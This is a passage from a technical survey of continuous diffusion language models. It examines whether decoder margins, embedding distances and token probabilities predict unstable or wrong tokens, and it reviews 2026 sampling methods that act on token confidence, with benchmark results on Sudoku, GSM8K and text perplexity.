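| Masked diffusion model | 123.73 | 0.478 |
| Another discrete diffusion model | 129.57 | 0.474 |

At low temperatures, CoDAR has a much lower perplexity than the discrete models, but its text is also less diverse. At a temperature of 1, diversity is about equal and the discrete models have the lower perplexity. A better sampler reduces CoDAR's perplexity to 147.53, which is still higher than theirs. With only 25 steps, CoDAR's perplexity is slightly lower than that of both discrete models (212.32 against 221.63 and 232.78), but its text is slightly less diverse. Dieleman warns in *Continuous diffusion language models* that researchers in this field can mistake different settings of the trade-off between quality and diversity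 for real differences between models. A fairer comparison would also have varied the temperature of the discrete models.

On LM1B, a benchmark of news sentences, CoDAR had a perplexity of 104.76, compared with 167.47 for an earlier model that also runs diffusion on contextual vectors. Its diversity was lower here too, at 0.326 against 0.580, so part of the improvement may come from more predictable word choices.

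These results are stronger evidence that a good decoder is needed than that rounding causes most of the gap. Real text loses some fluency when CoDAR encodes and decodes it, with perplexity rising from 16.75 to 25.07. Text decoded from generated vectors has a perplexity of about 50 to 66 at similar diversity, so much of the remaining gap seems to come from the vectors themselves.

Increasing the number of dimensions from 64 to 768 also raised recovery from 84.1 to 91.5 percent, but it made the vectors harder for the denoiser to generate. At a temperature of 1, the perplexity of generated text rose from 164.90 to 523.07.

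Replacing the Transformer with a linear decoder gave a slightly lower perplexity, 153.44, but cut diversity from 0.484 to 0.124. The linear decoder's text was highly repetitive, which the perplexity score alone would not show.

### Uncertainty in reading and uncertainty in producing

CoDAR's decoder gives a probability for every token, which Diffusion-LM's denoiser does not. Like LangFlow's final probabilities, these describe how a finished set of vectors maps to tokens. They don't measure how close the denoiser came to producing different vectors.

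Suppose that partway through generation, the odds between "dog" and "cat" are 60 to 40. If the sampler continued many times from that point with fresh noise, 60 percent of runs might end on a clear vector for "dog" and the rest on a clear vector for "cat". In either case, the decoder might assign 99 percent probability to the matching word. The uncertainty about the word is about 0.97 bits across all the runs, but the decoder's probability reflects only the 0.08 bits left after any one run.

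Conversely, all the uncertainty can be in the decoding step. If an encoder gave "dog" and "cat" almost identical vectors, every run could end at the same point, and the decoder might give "dog" a probability of 60 percent. The overall odds would be the same as before.

Raising the decoder's temperature cannot reveal uncertainty in producing the vectors, because it only changes the token probabilities the decoder computes from those same vectors. Detecting that uncertainty would require repeated runs of the denoiser or a record of its predictions at earlier steps.

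CoDAR's probabilities need careful interpretation, even as a measure of how well the decoder reads vectors. In the recovery test, which used vectors from real text, the decoder misread about one token in six when the vectors had 64 dimensions. A low probability may therefore mean only that the vectors were too short to distinguish the token from other candidates.

High probabilities can mislead too, because the decoder also relies on the words it has already written. After "New", it may give "York" a high probability even if the second vector is uninformative, so uncertainty about the city shows up only in the probability of the first word. Even when the decoder was given only noise, its output had a lower perplexity than real writing, although it was extremely repetitive. Fluent text from such a capable decoder is therefore weak evidence that the denoiser worked.

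Model designers can partly choose how much of the uncertainty belongs to the decoder. In most continuous models, the final vectors determine the tokens almost completely, as He, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding*. The denoiser therefore makes nearly all the word choices. Their model moves many of these choices to the decoder. It divides a text of 1,024 tokens into eight blocks and uses diffusion to generate one vector per block. Each vector summarises only what comes before its block, and a decoder then writes the blocks in parallel, each from left to right.

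This decoder has to choose among plausible tokens. On unseen real text, its average loss corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent for the true token. When He and colleagues let each vector also encode its own block, which narrowed the decoder's choices, perplexity was 8 to 16 percent higher at the same level of variety.

The diffusion stage still determines part of the content. Replacing the generated vectors with an average vector for each block raised the rate of abrupt topic changes from 12–14 percent to 30–47 percent. The decoder's probabilities therefore cover the choice of words within a block, but uncertainty about the topic remains in the diffusion stage, which has no token probabilities.

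## Controlled tests: does the margin predict unstable or wrong tokens?

Recovery tests do not work on text that a model generates, because there is no original text to recover. Du and Ma instead use the token choices of ELF's own decoder as the reference. Their study is the most direct test so far of what a margin predicts. In their results, "agreement" means choosing the same token as the decoder, and that token may not be correct.

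### Three ways to read the same vectors

Du and Ma convert ELF's final contextual vectors to tokens in three ways. The first is ELF's full decoder, which processes all positions together. The second is a linear readout, a single matrix plus a constant for each token, which processes each position separately. They train it after generation to copy the decoder's choices. The third is lookup, which needs no training. It compares each vector with the static embeddings in T5's table and picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction.

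After training on 16,384 passages, the linear readout agreed with the decoder on 97.17 percent of tokens in 512 newly generated ones. With only 1,024 training passages, it still reached 96.32 percent. The few disagreements raised the text's perplexity from 24.7 with the decoder to about 26.3 with the readout. On AURORA-LM, a continuous model with a separately trained decoder, a new readout reached 95.74 percent agreement. Without retraining, the same readouts reached only about 90 percent on versions of the two models that summarise news articles.

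Lookup agreed with the decoder on about 93 percent of tokens, but only when it compared vectors by direction. The table shows the results for other rules on 1,024 passages.

| Lookup rule | Agreement with the decoder |
|---|---|
| Most similar direction (cosine) | 93.4% |
| Largest dot product | 81.7% |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 3.4% |
| Most similar direction, with token labels shuffled | about 0% |

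The third row shows that the nearest embedding in ELF almost never belongs to the token the decoder chooses. The distance to it therefore carries almost no information about that choice, which is a serious problem for using nearest distance as confidence. Du and Ma conclude that direction identifies the token, while length and straight-line distance do not.

A mismatch in length alone can produce such a failure. Suppose a generated vector is at (1, 0), "dog" is at (10, 0) and "cat" is at (3, 4). The vector points exactly towards "dog", but it is 9 away from "dog" and only about 4.5 away from "cat". This may be what happens in ELF, because its denoiser learns to produce contextual vectors, which point in similar directions to the vectors in T5's static table but are not the same points. Diffusion-LM's denoiser does learn to produce the embeddings in its table, so the 3.4 percent figure does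 not apply to it.

High agreement between lookup and a decoder is not always informative either. In LangFlow, lookup in the model's own embedding table matched 89.69 percent of the final choices. But LangFlow's network has a direct linear link from the vector to the token scores through the same embeddings, so the two methods share part of their calculation.

### The lookup's own margin

The lookup is also the closest thing to a test of the distance margin. Its signal is the gap between the highest and second-highest cosines. For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the distance margin is twice this gap.

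Du and Ma sorted positions by the gap and replaced the lookup's token with the decoder's wherever the gap was smallest. Replacing the lowest 10 percent raised agreement from 93.37 to 96.77 percent, and replacing the lowest 20 percent raised it to 99.73 percent. The following rates of disagreement before any replacement are calculated from these figures.

| Positions, sorted by gap | Share where lookup and decoder disagree |
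|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 34% |
| Next 10% | 30% |
| Other 80% | 0.3% |

If positions in the same group count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.91. A geometric margin can therefore find most of the places where the rounding method matters. It is much worse at separating the bad positions from the others it flags. About two thirds of the flagged positions already agreed with the decoder, and the tenth with the lowest margins was hardly worse than the next tenth.

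The linear readout's margin was more efficient. In a test where the readout disagreed with the decoder on 2 percent of tokens, the 5 percent of positions with the lowest readout margins included 94.6 percent of the disagreements. Using the decoder's tokens at those positions lowered perplexity from 24.82 to 23.85, close to the decoder's 23.65. Both tests used the same passages to set the cutoffs and evaluate them, so a fixed threshold might do worse on new text.

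### How the margin grows during generation

Du and Ma ran the full decoder on the predicted vectors at each of 32 generation steps for 512 passages and recorded the logit margin at every position. They summarise a passage by its 10th-percentile margin, the value that nine tenths of its tokens exceed. This margin rose from 0.049 at the first step to 12.30 at the last, while the decoder's average entropy fell from 6.18 to 0.018 nats. An entropy of 6.18 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 480 tokens, and a logit margin of 12.30 means odds of more than 200,000 to 1 for the top token over the runner-up.

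These figures describe whichever token scored highest at the time, and that token can change. A smaller test instead tracked the token that ended up in the finished text. Its margin is its score minus the highest score among the other tokens, so the margin is negative when another token scores higher.

| Step | Tokens that already match the finished text | Low-end margin of the final token |
|---|---|---|
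| 0 | 1.0% | −19.4 |
| 20 | 76.2% | −10.4 |
| 24 | 89.5% | 0.76 |
| 31 | 99.96% | 12.57 |

At step 20, three quarters of positions already had their final token. But at roughly a tenth of positions, the final token scored more than 10 below another token, which means odds of over 30,000 to 1 against it. These tokens still ended up in the output because later steps changed the vectors.

Some kinds of token take longer to reach a high margin or never do. Across 523,578 positions, 94.7 percent reached a margin of 8 and stayed above it, compared with 79.8 percent for numbers and 81.4 percent for rare tokens. Almost every position still settled on its final token, so many numbers settled without a high margin. This may reflect real uncertainty, since many different numbers can fit the same sentence. A single cutoff would therefore flag a far larger share of numbers than of ordinary words, whether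 or not the numbers are wrong.

Margins from different models are not directly comparable, because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the margins but not the chosen tokens. When Du and Ma rescaled vectors from inside GPT-2, the low-end margin of the correct tokens moved from −126.63 to −22.85, but the token choices stayed the same. Even within one model, a higher margin does not always come with better text, as the next table shows.

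| Model and sampler | Low-end margin at the end | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ELF, 32 steps with added noise | 12.27 | 23.85 |
| ELF, 32 steps without added noise | 11.28 | 45.31 |
| ELF compressed to need fewer steps, 8 steps | 7.39 | 21.87 |

The first two rows use the same network and have similar margins, but one has nearly twice the perplexity of the other. The compressed model has the lowest margin and the lowest perplexity. Its text is slightly less varied, which accounts for some of its lower perplexity.

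### Confident endings to different texts

In the earlier example, the decoder was confident in each run, even though some runs ended on "dog" and others on "cat". Du and Ma measured how large this uncertainty between runs can be. They generated four passages from each of 256 sets of starting noise, changing only the noise added during generation. On average, the four passages had the same token at 29.9 percent of positions, but the average low-end margin at the end was still 12.37.

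The position-by-position figure exaggerates the difference, since one extra word shifts everything after it. But the passages were also only loosely related in meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, the typical similarity was 0.22 between two passages from the same start and 0.02 between passages from different starts. A high final margin therefore predicts only very weakly whether the model would choose the same token again.

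Raising the decoder's temperature from 0.4 to 1.5 did not restore the alternatives, since at least 99 percent of tokens still matched the top choice.

A passage can also drift from one topic to another even when its tokens have high margins. In 1,000 passages generated in 32 steps, neighbouring sentences were about as similar as in real web text (0.396 against 0.386), but the first and last sentences were much less similar than in real text (0.067 against 0.292).

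### Predicting later changes and text quality

Both the margin and the number of settled tokens rise as generation proceeds, so that shared trend alone could produce a correlation between them across steps. Du and Ma therefore compared 64 passages at the same step. They predicted what share of each passage's current tokens would match its finished text, using the decoder's entropy and two measures of how much the predicted vectors were changing. Then they added the low-end margin as a predictor and measured how much R² (the share of variation explained) improved on passages not used for fitting.

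The improvement was largest at step 16, about halfway through generation, where R² rose by 0.183. It was smaller but still positive at the other tested steps between 12 and 28. At the last step, nearly every token matched, so there was almost nothing left to predict. The margin therefore contains information beyond how far generation has progressed. But these predictions are for whole passages, so they don't show how reliably the margin identifies the individual tokens that will change.

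A second test used the final margins of 128 passages to predict their perplexity. Measures of how much the vectors had changed during generation gave an R² of 0.061. Adding the low-end margin raised it to 0.179, while adding the mean margin instead made the prediction slightly worse. This may be because the mean mostly reflects easy tokens, such as punctuation and common words, whose margins are high in good and bad passages alike. The results suggest that a passage's lowest margins are a better single measure of confidence than its average margin.

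Low margins seem to reflect a problem with the generated vectors and not just difficult words. Du and Ma passed generated text back through T5 and gave the resulting clean vectors to the decoder. The tokens and their neighbours were the same, so only the vectors differed. The clean vectors' margins were higher by 7.98 at the 1st percentile and by 1.56 at the 10th, but slightly lower at the median. The denoiser had produced clear vectors for most tokens and unusually unclear ones for a small minority.

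They also tried changing the margin directly. Halfway through generation, they moved each predicted vector part of the way towards the direction of its nearest token embedding, a mild version of clamping. The final low-end margin rose by 0.085 and perplexity fell by 0.49. Moving the vectors the opposite way lowered the margin by 0.186 and raised perplexity by 0.49, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. This makes the link between margin and perplexity less likely to be a coincidence. The effect on perplexity was small, though, considering that moving the vectors towards the embeddings changed more than a quarter of the tokens.

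### When a high margin protects a token

A token changes when a shift in the vectors uses up its margin. How large a shift that takes depends on the decoder's sensitivity, the most that a shift of length 1 can change the gap between the token's score and any rival's:

safe distance = margin / sensitivity

If the margin is 12 and the sensitivity is 4, no shift shorter than 3 can change the token. Doubling every score would double both the margin and the sensitivity, so this safe distance, unlike the margin, does not depend on the scale of the scores.

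The rule is valid only if the sensitivity bound holds over the whole region the shift might reach. Du and Ma give a one-dimensional example where the margin at point x is 1 + x − 100x². At x = 0 the margin is 1, and within 0.01 of that point the slope is never more than 3, which suggests a safe distance of 1/3. But at x = 0.2, which is within that distance, the margin is −2.8.

Finding the true maximum sensitivity of a large network is impractical, so Du and Ma estimate the safe distance from the slope at the current vector, considering only the two strongest rivals. A sharp bend in the scores or a third rival could therefore make the estimate too high.

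The margin alone gives some information about a token's stability. One test corrupted ELF's final vectors by different amounts and checked 663,552 positions. At positions with low margins, the share of tokens that stayed the same fell from 94 percent with the smallest errors to below 10 percent with the largest. At positions with high margins, 98.1 percent stayed the same even with the largest errors.

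The margin did less well at predicting which individual tokens would change under shifts aimed at the strongest rival. The tests covered the released ELF model and ten other trained versions. In the nine cases that included both changed and unchanged tokens, the raw margin's AUROC ranged from 0.423, which is worse than chance, to 0.859. Dividing the size of the shift by the estimated safe distance gave AUROCs between 0.806 and 1.000.

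That comparison favors the second score because only that score includes the size of the shift, and a larger shift is more likely to change a token. When Du and Ma divided the size of the shift by the margin alone, much of the difference disappeared. Taking sensitivity into account still increased the AUROC in all nine cases, but by only 0.004 to 0.075, and in four of them the improvement could have been due to chance. It did not consistently help for shifts in random directions.

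Of 198 shifts shorter than the estimated safe distance, 27 changed the token. Many of these shifts came from the same passages, so one in seven is not a reliable general failure rate. But even one valid exception shows that the estimate does not guarantee a stable token, and one of the 27 involved an ordinary, uncorrupted generated vector.

The direction of a shift can matter far more than its length. When Du and Ma rounded each number in a set of clean vectors to one of three values, only 58 to 70 percent of the tokens stayed the same. At least 99.7 percent stayed the same when they instead shifted the vectors exactly as far from their targets in other directions.

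The full decoder's choice of token at one position can also depend on the vectors at other positions. The researchers kept eight vectors in each passage fixed and altered the vectors around them. The linear readout, which reads each position alone, gave the same tokens at the fixed positions, but the full decoder changed between 1.1 and 2.4 percent of them. Neither nearest distance nor the distance margin could have predicted these changes, because both depend only on the vector at the fixed position.

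### Which disagreements are worth correcting

The linear readout is most likely to disagree with the decoder at positions where the margin is low. Du and Ma tested whether those positions are also the best ones to correct. If the readout disagrees with the decoder on ten tokens in a passage, for example, they replace five of them with the decoder's choices and vary only the rule for picking the five. Every version of the passage then agrees with the decoder on the same number of tokens, so any difference in quality must come from which tokens they corrected.

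Correcting the tokens with the lowest decoder margins first was worse than picking tokens at random. Perplexity was 1.8 percent higher for ELF and 1.3 percent higher for AURORA-LM. Correcting rare tokens first gave perplexity about 1 percent lower than random in both models. The three methods ranked the same when a different language model scored the text. On news summaries, correcting low-margin tokens first also made the output less similar to the reference summaries than random correction did, while correcting rare tokens first made it slightly more similar.

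In a later test on the same summaries, they corrected the tokens with the highest decoder margins first. Perplexity was 10 percent lower than with random correction, and similarity to the reference rose by 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. Both improvements were larger than those from correcting rare tokens first.

A plausible explanation is that a low decoder margin often means two tokens fit almost equally well, so the margin can show that a choice is fragile without showing that it is important. If the decoder scores "big" just above "large" and the readout picks "large", correcting it to "big" hardly changes the sentence. If the decoder scores "Paris" far above "London" and the readout picks "London", the correction matters a great deal.

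Low margins are still useful for finding errors. The repair test starts with a list of known disagreements, which requires running the full decoder on every token. Someone who has only the readout lacks that list, but low margins are a good guide to where the disagreements are. The value of checking a token depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do, and the margin mainly helps estimate the likelihood.

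The high-margin result also needs some caution because Du and Ma decided on that test after seeing the earlier results, and it covers only news summaries. High-margin tokens also differ from others in how common they are and how often they appear in the source article. For rare-first correction, a separate check of the summaries' consistency with their articles was inconclusive.

In a more practical test, Du and Ma chose whole summaries, instead of individual tokens, to run through the full decoder. A small model predicted how much the decoder would improve on the linear readout for each summary, using features such as the readout's confidence. They then used the decoder for the half with the largest predicted improvement. The average similarity score was 88.22, compared with 86.76 for the readout alone and 89.15 for the decoder alone. Using the decoder for half the summaries thus gave about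 61 percent of its benefit, compared with the 50 percent that a random half would have given.

### Using the margin to control generation

Du and Ma also used the margin to control the sampler. Stopping once the low-end margin stayed above 12 cut ELF's 64 steps by 17 percent, and 96.9 percent of the tokens matched those from a full run. But calculating the margin requires running the decoder during generation, and sampling with early stopping took 44 seconds, compared with 25 for ordinary sampling.

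Fixing individual positions once their margin passed 8 did much more damage. Perplexity rose from 23.8 to 38.7, and the final low-end margin fell from 12.3 to 2.6. Du and Ma do not identify the cause. The contrast with early stopping suggests that it is safer to use a high margin to judge when the whole passage is finished than to fix one token while its neighbours are still changing.

They also tried generating a second passage whenever the first had a low final margin, then having another language model choose between the two. Average perplexity fell from 24.0 to 21.8, so passages with low margins tended to be weaker. A single longer run with the same amount of computation did slightly better, at 20.4. They set the threshold at the median margin of 128 trial passages, so it should have triggered a second passage about half the time, but the rate ranged from 27 to 65 percent across four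 new batches.

### The missing test of distance against correct tokens

None of these experiments measures how often the chosen token is correct when the vector is a given distance from that token's embedding. A limited search found no study that does this for a model like Diffusion-LM, and theory cannot yet supply the answer. Davis and colleagues can calculate how often noise makes one particular wrong token nearer than the right one. They do not calculate the error rate for a whole vocabulary of arbitrary embeddings, because the comparisons with different wrong tokens are not independent.

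*Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) provides the nearest substitute, a calibration test on corrupted held-out text, for which the correct tokens are known. A denoiser trained only on fully hidden and fully revealed tokens could be poorly calibrated on nearly clean text. Adding intermediate states to the training improved its calibration there. This matters because a sampler tends to rely most on late predictions. But the test evaluates the denoiser's confidence, not a vector's distance from an embedding.

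Researchers have run comparable tests on masked diffusion models. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, measures expected calibration error on tasks including code and mathematics, and reduces it substantially without lowering overall accuracy.

A survey, *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), suggests measuring calibration separately for different noise levels, token types and steps. The same advice applies to distances, because their meaning also depends on the noise level and token type. For Diffusion-LM, researchers could start with a simple test: add noise to restaurant reviews, run the denoiser once, and record the distance margin and whether the nearest word was the original one. They would then have to check the resulting curve of accuracy against margin on reviews that the model wrote itself, probably with human readers.

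## Generation methods that act on token confidence

Another way to test a confidence signal is to let the sampler act on it. If keeping the most confident tokens gives better text than keeping the same number at random, the signal must carry some information about which tokens are ready. This evidence is indirect, because an improvement can also come from extra computation or other changes made at the same time. When Du and Ma fixed each position once its margin passed 8, ELF's text got worse. Several other methods from 2026 had better results. Most of them use networks trained on texts in which some positions are cleaner than others. This may help because the network learns to use finished tokens while their neighbours are still noisy.

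### Judging tokens after a full draft

Agarwal and colleagues built their method, Posterior Refinement, on a one-hot model called FMLM+, which can jump from pure noise to a complete text in a single run of the network. During training they leave a random set of positions clean, so the network also learns to write around existing tokens. Generation then proceeds in rounds:

1. The network turns fresh noise at every open position into a full draft, with a list of token probabilities at each position.
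2. The program keeps the top token wherever its probability is above a threshold, which is 0.999 in the main tests. If too few positions pass, it keeps the most confident ones until it reaches a minimum number.
3. The kept tokens stay fixed for good, and all other positions start again from noise.

By the relationship given earlier, a threshold of 0.999 is the same as keeping tokens with a rounding error below 0.002.

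Masked diffusion models often keep confident tokens first too, but they compute confidence before the other blanks are filled. Suppose again that a text is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". Before any draft exists, each word has a probability of 50 percent, however good the network is. In a full draft, the starting noise has already determined the city, so "New" and "York" can both have probabilities close to 1. Confidence is low mainly when the starting noise lies near the border between the two outcomes and the network blurs them. In a toy problem with two possible outcomes, Agarwal and colleagues show that confidence after the jump was high for most starting points and low near the border, while confidence before the jump was the same everywhere.

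A perfect version of this network would turn any starting noise into exact one-hot vectors, so its confidence would always be 1. Confidence therefore varies only because training is imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that these differences in confidence reflect the network's own uncertainty rather than the variety of acceptable texts.

An experiment tested the difference by generating complete Sudoku grids from an empty board, a task with a huge number of valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid grids for different numbers of network runs.

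| Method | 3 runs | 9 runs | 27 runs | 81 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 33.8 |
| Masked diffusion, most confident first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.2 |
| FMLM+, confidence before the draft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.8 |
| FMLM+, confidence after the draft | 22.2 | 87.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

With 81 runs, the masked model can fill one cell at a time, and choosing the most confident cell works very well. With 27 runs, it has to fill about three at a time, and the same rule does worse than a random order. One likely reason is that the most confident cells often constrain each other. If two cells in the same row can each hold only a 5 or a 7, both have fairly high confidence. But when the model chooses their digits independently, it picks the same digit for both half the time.

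The last two rows use the same network but differ in more than confidence. The after-draft version also takes its digits from a draft in which the network produced all the cells together, which alone would prevent many clashes. Keeping randomly chosen digits from each draft would separate the two effects, but the ablations do not include that comparison.

Evidence from individual cells is more direct. Agarwal and colleagues report that wrong digits in Sudoku drafts consistently had high rounding error, although they give no error rates or AUROC. Many digits with high rounding error may also have been correct, but that matters less for this method, because regenerating a correct digit only takes extra time, while keeping a wrong one spoils the grid permanently.

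On ordinary Sudoku puzzles rated hard, the method solved 71.2 percent with 4 runs and 81.4 percent with 16. The best competing diffusion model solved 58.4 percent with 128 runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method solved 19.0 percent with 32 runs, while no competing diffusion model exceeded 18.0 percent with 1,024 runs. An autoregressive model solved 63.3 percent.

The free-text results use perplexity under GPT-2 Large. On TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, perplexity fell from about 96 for a single draft to 7.40 after 32 runs. *CANDI*'s model had a perplexity of 46.32 with 128 runs. The refined stories were somewhat less varied, with an entropy of about 3.8 compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the other diffusion models, so safer word choices may explain part of the difference. On OpenWebText, FMLM+ matched or beat the other diffusion models with up to eight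 times fewer runs.

In the GSM8K ablations, accuracy depended on the details of the rule. With 32 runs, accuracy was 12.8 percent with the threshold alone, 7.8 percent with a schedule that kept a set number of the most confident tokens, and 19.0 percent with both. Reusing the original noise at rejected positions reduced accuracy to 14.4 percent, because the network tended to produce the same tokens again.

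### Letting confident tokens finish sooner

Most continuous models give every position the same noise level at each step. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Token Time Continuous Diffusion for Language Modeling*, let positions move at different speeds. Each position has a rank between 0 and 1, and its share of clean signal is

signal share = the value at that rank in a Beta(1/(1 − g), 1/g) distribution

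Here g is the overall progress of generation, from 0 to 1. The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 with an average of g, so some tokens are ahead of the overall progress and others are behind it. Halfway through, a token with rank 0.9 is about 80 percent signal, and a token with rank 0.1 is about 20 percent. All tokens finish at the end, and the sampler does not round any of them before then.

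The sampler measures confidence by the entropy of the token probabilities. It runs the network once on pure noise, together with any prompt or clues, and gives higher ranks to positions with lower entropy. The ranks stay the same throughout generation.

Training uses random ranks, so the same network can generate with either random or entropy-based ranks. Comparing the two is the cleanest test of a confidence rule among these methods. Bansal and Sanghavi made this comparison on Sudoku puzzles with about 25 clues, using one-hot vectors and networks with six million parameters. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

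| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, same noise level everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 20.96 |
| Continuous, random ranks | 1.01 | 22.27 | 36.75 | 37.89 |
| Continuous, ranks from entropy | 31.51 | 61.33 | 65.85 | 68.46 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 0.62 | 2.73 | 8.79 | 20.09 |
| Masked diffusion, lowest entropy first | 11.65 | 68.29 | 92.90 | 97.30 |

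Ranking by entropy with two steps did better than ranking at random with four, so the extra network run that entropy ranking requires cannot explain the gain. The entropy therefore carries information about which cells to settle first.

Different speeds also help without any confidence signal, as the first two rows show. Davis and colleagues applied Bansal and Sanghavi's formula with a fixed left-to-right order to school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose in three of four comparisons, in one case from 16.45 to 19.41 percent. A method that gives tokens different speeds should therefore be compared with random or fixed speeds as well as with a single speed for every token.

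With four or more steps, the masked model that fills in low-entropy cells first did best. It can recompute the entropies as the grid fills up, while the continuous model keeps the ranking it made from the clues alone. A cell that looked difficult may become easy once its neighbours are known.

The ranking uses confidence from before the draft, which suits puzzles with a single solution, where a cell is uncertain only because the network has not yet worked out the answer. In open-ended text with no prompt, the first prediction is based only on noise, so its entropy gives little information about which words will turn out to be easy. Bansal and Sanghavi also trained a model with 160 million parameters on OpenWebText, but they did not compare random and entropy-based ranks there. After extra training for fast generation, this model's perplexity was lower than that of a similar discrete model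 at four steps (249 against 306) but higher at eight (228 against 128), with about the same entropy.

### Giving uncertain tokens more denoising

Rekesh, Rector-Brooks and Liu, in *Inverse-Confidence Sampling for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, favour uncertain tokens instead. At each step, their sampler divides a set amount of denoising among the positions in inverse proportion to their confidence, so a token with a confidence of 0.3 gets three times as much as one with a confidence of 0.9. They argue that informative parts of the text then appear early and provide context for the remaining tokens.

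The rule works with existing models without retraining, so any change in the output comes from the sampler. Rekesh and colleagues compared it with uniform denoising on images of handwritten digits, news sentences from LM1B, and OpenWebText. They report substantially better samples on all three and describe the results as state of the art among comparable models.

Uneven denoising speeds can help on their own, so an improvement over uniform denoising is not enough to show that the confidence values are informative. The strongest test would shuffle the confidence values among the positions, which would keep the speeds equally uneven but remove their connection to the tokens.

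### Returning doubtful tokens to noise

Davis and colleagues use confidence to undo token choices. Their model, SemiCat, combines DoubleCat and clean positions, as described earlier. Its basic sampler moves the noisy vectors towards the denoiser's predictions. At random moments, it also reveals some positions by replacing each vector with the one-hot vector of a token, which then stays fixed.

The improved sampler records the probability of each token when it reveals it. At every later step, the token may go back to being noisy, with probability

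chance of return = 0.75 × (0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − recorded probability))

A token revealed at a probability of 0.6 has a 41 percent chance of being returned to noise at each of the sampler's 256 steps, and even one revealed at 0.99 still has a 19 percent chance. The sampler mixes a returned token with the amount of noise set for the current step. Late in generation, the token is still clearly visible through the noise, so the denoiser can restore it or replace it based on the tokens around it.

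The sampler reveals positions at random, regardless of confidence, at a pace that keeps the number of revealed tokens on schedule. It also adds some fresh noise to the unrevealed positions and always takes the most probable token.

On the school mathematics problems, the best accuracy rose from 41.09 percent with the basic sampler to 49.94 percent with the new one. When both samplers always took the most probable token, the increase was larger, from 38.06 to 49.94 percent. The share of programs with name errors fell from 13.04 to 4.38 percent.

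Davis and colleagues do not test the parts of the new sampler separately, so it is unknown how much of this comes from confidence. The sampler also changes the pace of revealing and the added noise, and giving every token repeated chances to change could correct many mistakes even without using confidence. A simple test would be to return tokens at the same average rate regardless of their recorded probability.

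### Commitment that follows from the training process

Jutras-Dubé and colleagues do not add a confidence rule to a finished model. In their sticky jump diffusions, the rate of commitment follows from the balance described earlier, and the denoiser's token probabilities divide it among the tokens:

rate of committing to a token = weight × estimated probability of that token

In the paper's experiments, the weight depends only on the noise level, so the probabilities affect which token a position commits to, but not when. If the odds between "dog" and "cat" are 60 to 40, a position that commits becomes "dog" 60 percent of the time.

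Distance to an embedding would matter under a different setting, in which a token that leaves its embedding during training lands closer to it than ordinary noise would place it, then drifts outwards. A vector near an embedding would then probably have left recently, so in generation it should commit sooner. For example, if vectors have two dimensions and newly released ones have half the usual spread, the new ones would be four times as concentrated at the embedding (scaled down to match the noise level) as vectors released at the start, but only a fifth as concentrated 1.4 noise standard deviations away. Among these methods, only this rule would make closeness to an embedding trigger commitment. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues recommend the simpler setting as the default, so the distance rule remains untested.

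The Sudoku results show that accuracy can change a lot without confidence-based timing. One version added noise to each cell separately and solved 47.12 percent of the puzzles. Another version, which commits at the same rates, centred the noise for each cell on a blend of the cells that share its row, column or box, and solved 95.65 percent. The 47.12 percent figure is an average over six training runs, several of which failed almost completely, so the blending seems to have made training more reliable as well as improving accuracy.

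### Useful thresholds without calibration

None of these rules requires calibrated confidence. Bansal and Sanghavi's ranking uses only the order of the entropies. A threshold uses the values themselves, but a designer can adjust it until the results are good. If tokens given a probability of 0.999 were right only 97 percent of the time, and those given 0.9 only 60 percent, keeping the first group and regenerating the second could still work well.

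In Posterior Refinement's tests on hard Sudoku puzzles with 16 runs, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 increased the share solved from 56.3 to 81.4 percent. Small error rates per digit can produce a gap this large because every digit must be right. If a puzzle has 50 blanks and each digit is independently right 99 percent of the time, the whole grid is right only 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, the figure is 95 percent. Each observed solve rate is lower than the corresponding figure. This could mean that the model was overconfident, but solve rates alone cannot show that, because the rule also accepts some lower-probability digits to meet its minimum number.

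The best threshold also depends on the available computation. On GSM8K, a threshold of 0.99 did better than 0.999 with four runs (5.7 against 2.9 percent) but worse with 32 (16.6 against 19.0 percent). A stricter threshold leaves more tokens to regenerate, which helps only if there are enough runs to regenerate them.

Masked diffusion shows a similar trade-off. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a confidence threshold to a model and lets the number of runs vary. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 increased accuracy on 1,319 test problems from 28.58 to 43.06 percent, but the average number of runs rose from 7.64 to 57.59. Most of the accuracy gain came from the earlier increases, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubled the number of runs for less than half a percentage point. At the same threshold of 0.9, a version trained with a different objective reached 49.43 percent in 17.83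 runs. A threshold of 0.9 can therefore mean different things even in closely related models.

Improving accuracy on a single attempt can also reduce variety. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* reports that masked models give better single answers when they keep high-confidence tokens first, but explore fewer lines of reasoning, which limits how much they gain from several attempts at the same problem. Clamping had a similar effect in Buzzard's experiments.

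Unlike the clamping experiments, these methods compare confidence across positions. They measure it with token probabilities, entropies or one-hot rounding errors, and none of the tests uses the distance to the nearest embedding in a learned space. The Sudoku results therefore cannot be applied to a model like Diffusion-LM, where a vector can lie close to the embedding of a token that the denoiser has ruled out.

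### Whether the rules conflict

The rules differ in when they measure confidence and in what they do with uncertain tokens.

| Method | When it measures confidence | What happens to uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior Refinement | After each full draft | They start again from noise |
| Token Time Continuous Diffusion | Once, before generation | They stay noisy for longer |
| Inverse-Confidence Sampling | At each step | They receive more denoising |
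| SemiCat's improved sampler | When it reveals a token | They return to noise more often |
| Sticky jump diffusions, as tested | Not used for timing | They commit at the same rate as others |

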